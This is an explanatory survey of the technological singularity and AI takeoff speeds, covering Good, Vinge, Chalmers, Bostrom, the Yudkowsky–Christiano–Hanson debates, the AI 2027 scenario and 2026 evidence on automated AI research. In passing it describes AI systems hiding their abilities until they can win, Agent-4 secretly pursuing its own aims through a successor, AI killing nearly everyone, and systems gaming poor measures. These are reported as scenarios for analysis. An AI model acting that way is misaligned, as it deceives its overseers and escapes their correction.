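# The technological singularity: whether it would come abruptly or gradually, and when

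## What the singularity is, and what "abrupt" and "gradual" mean

The technological singularity is the hypothesised point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable to humans. People design machines by thinking, so a machine that thinks better than people could take over the designing, and its successors might improve much faster than human engineers could manage. Writers who accept this argument disagree about the pace. Some expect an abrupt passage from human-level machines to vastly superior ones, taking months or less, while others expect a gradual one, taking years or decades with visible stages along the way. Sceptics doubt that the singularity will happen at all.

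The disagreement is harder to follow because "singularity" has had several meanings since the 1950s, and "slow" and "fast" have no agreed scale. One well-known definition of a slow takeoff, for example, has the world economy doubling in four years.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term "singularity" comes from a conversation between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, who were friends. Ulam (1958) recalled it in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir he wrote after von Neumann's death. They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. In Ulam's paraphrase, that progress gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is no longer well-behaved. For example, 1/x grows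 without limit as x approaches zero and has no value at zero. The remark is a single second-hand sentence about technology in general and does not mention thinking machines.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought machine intelligence into the idea of the singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the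 last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations omit this condition.

Only a small part of the paper is about the explosion. Most of it develops a theory of how groups of brain cells carry meaning. Perhaps for that reason, Good did not say how much better each machine would be than its predecessor, or how long each round of design would take. If every round took twenty years and brought a small gain, his premises would still be true, but nobody would call the result an explosion. Much of the present dispute about speed is over these two quantities.

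Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, did more than anyone to spread the term. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, listed four routes to intelligence above the human level:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
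- links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and he expected the event within about thirty years mainly because hardware was improving steadily. He suspected that the routes that enhance people would be easier than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. The later debate has mostly been about AI alone.

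Vinge expected the change to be fast because of an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds that ran such trials faster still would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. He called the event a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wondered what the world would look like a month or two afterwards, or a day or two, but admitted that he had only analogies to offer. The analogy with evolution supports a great difference between before and after, but it is much weaker evidence about how long the change would take, because the rise of humankind, his own comparison, took many thousands of years.

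He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" is a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without reaching one human insight. Either kind of superhumanity would satisfy his definition, but ordinary technical progress would not. Without superhuman intelligence, he foresaw only a glut of technical riches, and he read von Neumann's remark as being about ordinary progress.

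### Three claims under one name

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for largely unrelated claims. Yudkowsky (2007), an early theorist of AI risk, sorted them into three schools, which he named accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, associates these schools with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, respectively.

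Accelerating change is the claim that technology as a whole speeds up its own development, so people who expect roughly as much change ahead as they have seen in their own lives expect too little. A stronger version holds that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, that forecasters can extend into the future. The event horizon is the claim that people cannot foresee what minds far cleverer than their own would do. It is named after the edge of a black hole, from behind which no light returns. The intelligence explosion is the runaway process Good described, in which machines improve the machines that come after them.

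Someone can accept any one of these claims without the others. A forecaster who extends smooth curves past the arrival of superhuman machines in effect denies that prediction breaks down there. A runaway could begin after decades of little progress in other technology. Prediction could fail even if machines took a century to pass the human level, because the difficulty comes from their being more intelligent than we are and has little to do with speed. Good conflated two of the claims when he asked who he was to guess the design principles of later machines.

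Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the others. A chart showing that computing keeps getting cheaper supports accelerating change, but it does not show whether machines can take over designing better machines. The debate over whether the singularity would come abruptly or gradually is mostly about the runaway.

### How AI systems improve

A current AI system is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer works through large amounts of text, images or practice problems and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the system's answers. Compute is the computing power used to train and run systems and to carry out research experiments. Systems improve when developers use more compute, and also when researchers find methods that get more out of the same amount. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions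 or tasks with a way of scoring the answers. A benchmark stops being informative once the best systems get nearly everything right.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more. The process can start small. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a programming assistant that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI. More advanced systems might do 2%, 5% or 50%, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which by the essay's definition can do anything humans do, could do 100%.

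Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every period, so the doubling time stays constant. It can be slow. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Growth is faster than exponential when the percentage itself keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, part of a textbook from a French centre for AI safety, links slow takeoffs with linear or exponential growth and fast takeoffs with faster-than-exponential growth. This division is too simple, because some people who expect a slow takeoff also expect faster-than-exponential growth, with a gentler start.

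### Takeoff and its yardsticks

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. An abrupt takeoff, also called a hard takeoff, fast takeoff or "foom", lasts from hours to months and leaves little time to react. A gradual takeoff, also called a soft or slow takeoff, lasts years or decades.

Writers draw the line between fast and slow takeoffs in different places. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used three classes, which Daniel Kokotajlo set out in a short study for the research group AI Impacts. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong has two classes and counts anything from minutes to months as "hard". A three-month takeoff is therefore moderate under Bostrom's scheme and hard under LessWrong's. Neither scheme gives an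 exact test for when a takeoff begins or ends. "Human-level" is a poor marker for the beginning, because a machine can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across many actors. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling.

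Doubling output in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling it in one year takes 100%. The question is whether the world goes through a period of very fast growth before growth becomes faster still, or skips that period. In the fast scenario, as Christiano described it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Both outcomes would be far outside ordinary economic experience. Most governments would find a four-year takeoff alarmingly quick, though it would count as slow under Christiano's test and as moderate under Bostrom's classes.

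Kokotajlo searched historical estimates of world output for periods that would fail the test, in which output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times as many. He found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no known earlier doubling in 24,000 years. The older case coincides with the beginnings of agriculture and rests on very sparse records. On these estimates, nothing in the last five thousand years, including the Industrial Revolution, counts as a fast takeoff. Fast takeoffs have therefore been rare, but the record contains too few large transitions to rule much out.

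Economic output may be the wrong measure of takeoff speed. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. If the AI part starts small, it can grow quickly for years before it noticeably changes total output, and by then it may be close to taking over. The test would then classify the takeoff as "fast" even though the technology had developed slowly. Yudkowsky objected instead that Christiano's picture of the fast scenario is not the one its believers hold. Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay near 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, with no year of 3,000% growth. In both accounts, economic growth could look ordinary until very late.

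In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting, proposed measuring takeoff by the pace of progress in physical technology. She supposes that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves its own software for some months while the physical world changes little, and then produces in months, weeks or days what would have taken human researchers centuries. On the slow view, the self-improvement loop is incomplete until machines also automate the physical side of producing AI, so change is visible earlier and the transformation takes several years. She suspects that many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or merely to keep up its old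 pace, which amounts to no takeoff. Her measure describes what people outside AI companies would notice, but the rate of invention is much harder to measure than output.

### Four questions that people run together

When takeoff starts is a separate question from how long it lasts. Writers call the first question "timelines" and often confuse it with the second. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats the two separately and argues that an early start followed by a long takeoff is safest.

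Takeoffs also differ in continuity, which CeSIA describes as a measure of surprise. In a continuous takeoff, capabilities follow a trend that observers could have extended, while in a discontinuous one they depart suddenly from that trend. Finally, takeoffs differ in how many projects or systems lead. The textbook calls a takeoff unipolar if one project or system gains a decisive lead, and multipolar if many advance roughly together. These properties influence one another, since a fast takeoff gives rivals less time to catch up, but none of them determines the others.

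Suppose, for example, that no machine matches the best human researchers until 2075, and that the amount of research AI systems can do then grows by 5% a day. There is no sudden jump, and anyone who plotted the curve could estimate next week's figure. After 90 days the systems can do about 80 times as much research as at the start, and after 180 days about 6,500 times as much. This takeoff is late and continuous, but also hard.

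The numbers are invented, but serious forecasts follow the same pattern. Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its human employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that this workforce could produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year if it worked on AI research. The 100,000-fold increase is in the number of workers, and how much that would speed up research is contested.

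### Why the length matters

The length of a takeoff matters for catastrophic risk because safety work today proceeds largely by trial and error. When users find a way around a language model's rules, developers can fix the flaw in the next version. CeSIA points out that this cycle could continue in a slow takeoff, whereas in a fast one a system might become too powerful to modify safely before anyone fixed its flaws. In that case, safety measures would have to work the first time.

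Length also affects the balance of power. Cotra argued on Planned Obsolescence that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else. If the lead yields only slightly better products, it matters about as much as any other commercial advantage.

A longer takeoff would not be safer in every way. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* says that it is more likely on the whole to end well, but that AI would then cause massive economic and social change long before it surpassed people. Governments would have more time to respond, but AI would already be disrupting the world around them.

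## The case for an abrupt takeoff

Good did not say how much each round of design would improve the machines or how long it would take. Writers who expect an abrupt takeoff have tried to estimate both. Their older arguments are abstract enough to apply to any thinking machine. The newer ones concern language models, the companies that build them and the chips those companies already own.

### Chalmers's premises

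The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument so that critics could see which step they had to deny. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
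2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers added the words "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so if engineers learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will count as AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should manage it much faster. He judged intelligence by behaviour alone, which let him leave aside whether such a machine would be conscious. He admitted that every route to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

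Whether the second premise holds depends on how people first create AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Computer programs and learning algorithms are usually extendible. Biological reproduction is not, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected that simulated brains on fast hardware would soon help to find an extendible method.

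Chalmers supported the third premise with Good's argument. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some margin, and can build a machine that exceeds it by the same margin. If each successor can do likewise, the chain eventually reaches AI++. This step relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered it the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one to attack.

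If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers also described a case of diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations follow, so there is no explosion. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers.

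Some critics deny that "intelligence" is a single, measurable thing. Chalmers answered that the argument requires only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system build other systems with more of that ability. Other abilities would then grow to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. He thought such growth more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

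Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. His argument could therefore be sound even if the passage from AI to AI++ took fifty years, which would be a soft takeoff. He thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps, mainly because machines more intelligent than people would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

Chalmers kept this argument separate from a second one, the "speed explosion", which he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The second argument supposes that computer speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and that the designers are AI systems running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series finishes in four years. Chalmers noted that physical limits would eventually stop the speedup. The argument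 also assumes that factories can make each new chip as quickly as the designers think of it.

In his reply to the 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers (2012) restated the conclusion with the same long timescales. He was mildly disappointed that none focused on the proportionality thesis.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires.

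While people do all the design work, the number of engineers roughly fixes the effort. If recalcitrance is constant too, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Beyond a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of the effort, so the effort increases as the system improves. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

- If it stays constant, growth becomes exponential.
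- If it falls as intelligence rises, growth can become singular. When the growth rate is proportional to the square of intelligence, for example, a system that starts at 1 reaches 1/(1 − t) at time t, in suitable units, and goes to infinity at t = 1.
- If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the added difficulty cancels the added effort. Growth stays linear, even though a machine does all the work.

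The ratio is true by definition and cannot be used by itself to predict anything. Bostrom argues for a fast takeoff by giving reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level. One missing insight might hold a system back until someone finds it. A system that learns to read with real understanding could quickly absorb the world's libraries. People may also overestimate the gap in intelligence between a dull person and Einstein. The gap is small on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, so a machine might pass Einstein soon after passing the dull person. These are reasons to think recalcitrance could be low, not measurements of it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that both Chalmers and Bostrom give too little support for sustained rapid growth.

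Bostrom also argued that a fast takeoff could leave one project in charge of the world. He called a lead big enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". He compared the length of the takeoff with the gap between rival projects. In past technological races, the runner-up was typically some months or a few years behind. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably have finished its takeoff before the second begins.

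A three-month lead matters more the faster capability grows. The leader is about 19% ahead if capability doubles every year, but about 8,000 times as capable as the follower if it doubles every week. This assumes that the follower cannot catch up by stealing the leader's software or hiring its staff, and that no government steps in. Bostrom thought these events were less likely in a faster takeoff. A project could also have such an advantage and choose not to use it.

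### Yudkowsky and the chimpanzees

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky thought the takeoff could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting, but not decades.

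His best-known evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar. By the essay's figures, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky concluded that a modest change in design can produce an enormous change in a mind's abilities. Developers might therefore enlarge their systems many times with ordinary results, then enlarge one again and get a system that can take over the world.

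The essay also converts the comparison into a length of time. The seven million or so years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor are about 1.4% of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history, counted from a founding conference in the 1950s, is about one year. The essay calls this a very forced comparison, and there is no obvious reason why the two histories should be proportional.

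Christiano replied that natural selection made chimpanzees good at surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which has little to do with designing tools or passing on knowledge. Simple changes might have made them far better at these things, but evolution was not selecting for those skills. AI developers do look for such improvements, because useful systems make money. They should find them early and one at a time, so that usefulness rises fairly smoothly. He compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department. Sales leap when it finally sets one up, but few companies would wait so long to make such an easy gain.

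Yudkowsky agreed that the path to generality should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it, but he thought Christiano had missed what the human case shows about minds. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains later proved able to design nuclear power plants without having been selected for each of the skills involved. He concluded that there must be some fairly compact ability that carries over to a huge range of problems, and that a species without it does not get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. AI developers could come across that ability suddenly, as evolution did.

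The essay concludes that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. The comparison shows that small biological changes can have large effects, but it is much less informative about speed, because humans with essentially modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before they built cities. A Stone Age baby brought up in a modern family would probably become an ordinary modern adult, so much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from accumulated knowledge. This supports Christiano's view because knowledge accumulates slowly, but it also supports Yudkowsky's because an AI system can start with most of that knowledge in its training data.

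### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to go beyond analogies by asking about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its present ability to improve itself. His main evidence was that our ancestors' abilities did not level off as their brains grew. He inferred that the returns on extra brainpower could not have been falling steeply over that range.

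The same paper includes a partly hypothetical argument with Kurzweil, who expected the density of transistors on a chip to keep doubling about every year and a half even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine chip designers who think a million times faster than people. They would live through a year in 31 seconds, and through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. It would be strange if they still needed a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. In his view, the old trend reflects how fast human engineers think, so it should break when the engineers change. This is a strong argument against extending the old curve unchanged, but it does not show how much faster progress would become, since factories and experiments would not also speed up a million times.

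Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, one initial neutron leads to about a thousand in total and the reaction dies out. If the factor is 1.001, the reaction keeps growing, and the 10,000th generation is more than 20,000 times the size of the first. A tiny, continuous change in the factor determines whether the reaction dies out or explodes. In the same way, he argued, AI that is mediocre at improving itself might precede AI that is great at it by only a month, or an hour.

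*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* questions whether the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction fits. Neutrons escape or get absorbed, but an AI system does not lose an improvement once it has made it. The pace depends on whether the second improvement takes more or less time than the first. It might take more, because the easiest ideas have been used, or less, because the system is now better at finding ideas. Chalmers's proportionality thesis and Bostrom's concept of recalcitrance involve the same uncertainty.

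Yudkowsky had another reason to expect abrupt change, even if the underlying technology improves smoothly. The essay illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. People could also see little happen for a long time and then a great deal at once if regulation kept moderately capable systems from affecting the economy, or if a system with hostile aims hid its abilities until it could win.

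### Unused hardware

A takeoff would take years if each step required new chip factories. A hardware overhang would remove that obstacle. Suppose chips improve for decades while nobody knows the right algorithm for general intelligence. When somebody finds it, the world may already have far more computing power than the algorithm needs. The discoverer could then run the system much faster than a human thinks, or run a great many copies of it, without waiting for new chips. Yudkowsky imagined a working artificial brain that its owners make a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many processors.

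The overhang would be largest if the algorithm came last, after cheap hardware had piled up. So far, though, developers of language models have bought as many chips as they can and used them as they arrive, which leaves less idle hardware that a new algorithm could use.

A different kind of overhang remains. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same chips to run very many copies. Cotra and Piper's 100,000-fold increase in a laboratory's workforce involves a jump of this kind. A more efficient algorithm would also make every existing chip more productive at once.

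### Automated researchers

The modern case for an abrupt takeoff begins with a company training a system that can do AI research. The company runs many copies, which look for better training methods, better data and ways to run models with less compute. If they find a method that halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips or train a more capable system, so the next search begins with a stronger workforce. Improving software doesn't require building a factory, so the time between generations could shrink to weeks. Whether it would keep shrinking depends on the returns to research, which economists have tried to estimate.

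*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that the effective workforces of the leading AI companies would grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. According to the essay, taking this forecast seriously requires accepting that AI research consists largely of tasks such as making software more efficient and running experiments, that most of this work is software engineering, and that the models are close to skilled human competence. It also requires believing that the companies mean what they say about automating research and that their staff are telling the truth about how much code AI already writes. The essay also said that automated research might only make familiar progress somewhat faster.

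The best-known account of how the loop might run is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and several co-authors published in 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which builds its systems mainly to speed up its own research:

1. An early agent helps the staff write code, and the company's methods improve about 50% faster than they otherwise would.
2. A successor that never stops training roughly triples the pace. China steals a copy.
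3. The next system, Agent-3, writes code better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which the authors equate to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at thirty times normal speed.
4. Agent-3 helps to build Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed, and methods advance by about a year every week.
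5. The human researchers can no longer follow the work. Agent-4 has developed aims of its own and starts to design a successor that will serve them.

The story has two endings after OpenBrain discovers evidence of this. In one, the company presses on because it fears China, and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company shuts down Agent-4 and builds systems whose reasoning people can inspect.

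The scenario places most of these steps within a single year, but it assumes that progress speeds up by less than the labour grows. At the third step, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 1.5 million of the best coders, yet its research moves only about four times faster than normal, because coding is only one part of research and experiments use scarce computing time. Progress becomes abrupt at the next step, when AI also takes over the choice of experiments. A detailed story helps readers see how one stage could lead to the next, but the detail is not evidence that it will.

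### Patel's argument from mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that something like the later stages of such a story would happen soon. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

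He had changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026, by Patel's account, an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in 88 hours. The newsletter *AI #196* has since reported that Anthropic's Claude and a human mathematician proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another problem on the list. Their first proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Claude later cut it to 76,000.

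That kind of checking is central to Patel's explanation. When a computer can mark the answers, developers can give a model thousands of rounds of practice. He observed that on such tasks AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He thought AI research could be checked in the same way, because researchers can measure whether a new training method works.

A critic might answer that proving things is only part of mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quoted, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replied that this matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want to know which recipe gives a better model, while mathematicians want understanding and get limited value from a long list of settled conjectures. A machine that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas would therefore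 be very valuable to AI companies. His example was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. He cited the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented it two years earlier, since some of the main ideas were already in circulation. Such examples are easier to find in hindsight, when everyone knows which ideas to combine.

Critics also objected that someone has to define the measure before a machine can improve on it. With a poor measure, systems can raise their scores without becoming more capable. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel proposed several measures that he thought would be hard to cheat, including how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a system trained only on writings from before 1700 could work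 out general relativity. He added that methods developed for one task have often helped with many others. The transformer, for example, began as a way to improve translation.

AI researchers also could not automate progress by themselves if better data depended on experts in law or medicine. Patel therefore paid for a study in which a student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the improvement than design did. Most of the gain in data came from better filtering and from generating text with models, which AI researchers already do. The study covered public data for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it does not settle how much later stages depend on outside experts.

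Patel's figures for speed are his own estimates. He thought today's AI systems work about ten times as fast as humans. Since they can also work nights and weekends, he reckoned that each automated researcher would do roughly fifty times as much in a week as a human one. (Ten times the speed over 168 hours, against a 40-hour week, gives 42.) He expected automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more practice environments for training than exist now. He thought one year might bring as much progress as separated GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, from GPT-6 in 2026. The fifty-fold figure measures work per researcher, and progress may not speed up by as much. *AI 2027* assumed far more coding labour than that but only a fourfold gain in progress.

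### Which premises are empirical

Some of the premises are conceptual. For example, whether one scale of intelligence can cover people and machines is partly a matter of definition, and Chalmers showed how to avoid the question. The clause about defeaters is a condition that leaves open whether governments or companies will choose to stop.

The rest are empirical, and the first is that AI can take over nearly all of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence from inside one company. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. These are the company's own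 estimates, and they show rapid improvement but also many tasks that its agents cannot yet do alone.

An abrupt takeoff also requires each gain in research ability to bring the next one sooner, over many rounds and mostly without new chips. The results that machines can check must reflect general ability. For one project to gain a decisive advantage, its rivals must also be unable to copy its work in time.

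The most direct evidence on returns so far comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. A doubling of the pace is what we should expect early in the loop, but people who expect a gradual takeoff would predict it too, since both sides expect AI to speed up research before it replaces researchers.

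Well-informed forecasters still read this evidence differently. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave odds above 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Ege Erdil gave odds of around 20%.

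## The case for a gradual transition

Most people who expect a gradual takeoff agree that AI will speed up AI research. But they doubt that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the economy, or that an extremely powerful system could arrive before weaker ones had changed the world. Either doubt could prove wrong without weakening the other.

### Many small innovations

Hanson began his side of the 2008 debate by arguing that famous inventions account for only a small part of economic growth. Most growth, he said, comes from a vast number of small improvements that people in many places make as they use things, and that others then buy or copy. He expected AI to develop in the same way, because a machine able to do most human work would need an enormous amount of specific knowledge and many specialised tools, and no single team would discover more than a fraction of them. A project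 that tried to improve itself in isolation would lose access to everyone else's discoveries and would probably fall behind rivals that traded.

Hanson offered the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. Engelbart's laboratory, which built the first computer mouse in the 1960s, set out to make tools that would help its own staff make better tools. The computer industry eventually adopted many of its ideas, but the laboratory never outgrew the industry. A loop of self-improvement can therefore be too weak to cause runaway growth. The example is weaker evidence about AI, because Engelbart's loop always depended on human brains, which did not improve.

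Hanson uses "gradual" to mean that change spreads across the whole economy, though it could still be very fast. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before, and output rose a few hundredfold before the next took over. He thought this pattern weakly suggested that a fourth mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

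If output now doubles every 23 years, a hundredfold speed-up would make it double every twelve weeks, or grow roughly twentyfold in a year. No government has ever had to react to change that fast. But no single laboratory would own such an economy, because firms everywhere would be growing together. Three growth modes are very few cases from which to predict a fourth, and the output figures for the hunting era rest largely on guesses about population.

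Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be simulated brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that this looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain simulation. Hanson's argument about small innovations doesn't depend on that prediction. But language models raise a different difficulty for the argument, because a company can put much of the world's written knowledge into one system in a single training run, without discovering it piece by piece.

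### A slightly worse version comes first

In 2018 Christiano argued for gradual change without relying on Hanson's account of innovation. For almost any useful thing, people can work out how to build a slightly worse version first. If many teams are trying, one will build that version and put it to use. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be powerful enough to transform the economy. The extremely powerful AI would then arrive in a world that earlier systems had already changed, so Christiano expects output to double over a four-year period before it doubles within a single year.

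Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that the gap between them might be very short. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses one estimate of such a gap, the researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast that about three years would separate AI able to do 20% of human jobs from AI able to do all of them. In his model, AI speeds up research more as it improves, so the last stages take the least time. This transition is gradual in that capabilities don't jump, but it would be shorter than many governments' terms of office.

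Christiano also cited historical examples, such as the fairly smooth curve of British economic output through the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky replied that some inventions had no useful forerunner. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had built a cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions, and the Wright brothers did not succeed by enlarging an aeroplane that almost flew.

Christiano's principle assumes that many capable people are pursuing the same goal. Few people were working on digital money before Bitcoin, but companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so valuable intermediate steps are less likely to be overlooked. The principle is weaker if hardly anyone is looking for a crucial idea. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

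### Jumps in the history of technology

Both sides had picked examples that suited them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) tried more systematically to find out how often technology jumps. The researchers collected inventions that might have been sudden advances, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each invention, they looked for a measure with historical data, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day. They then extended the earlier trend and counted how many years ahead of it each new value came.

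Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 a year, stands at 600, and reaches 800 five years later. The rise of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so it came 95 years early. The researchers counted anything more than ten years early as a substantial jump and anything more than 100 years early as a large one. They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new value plainly broke with it.

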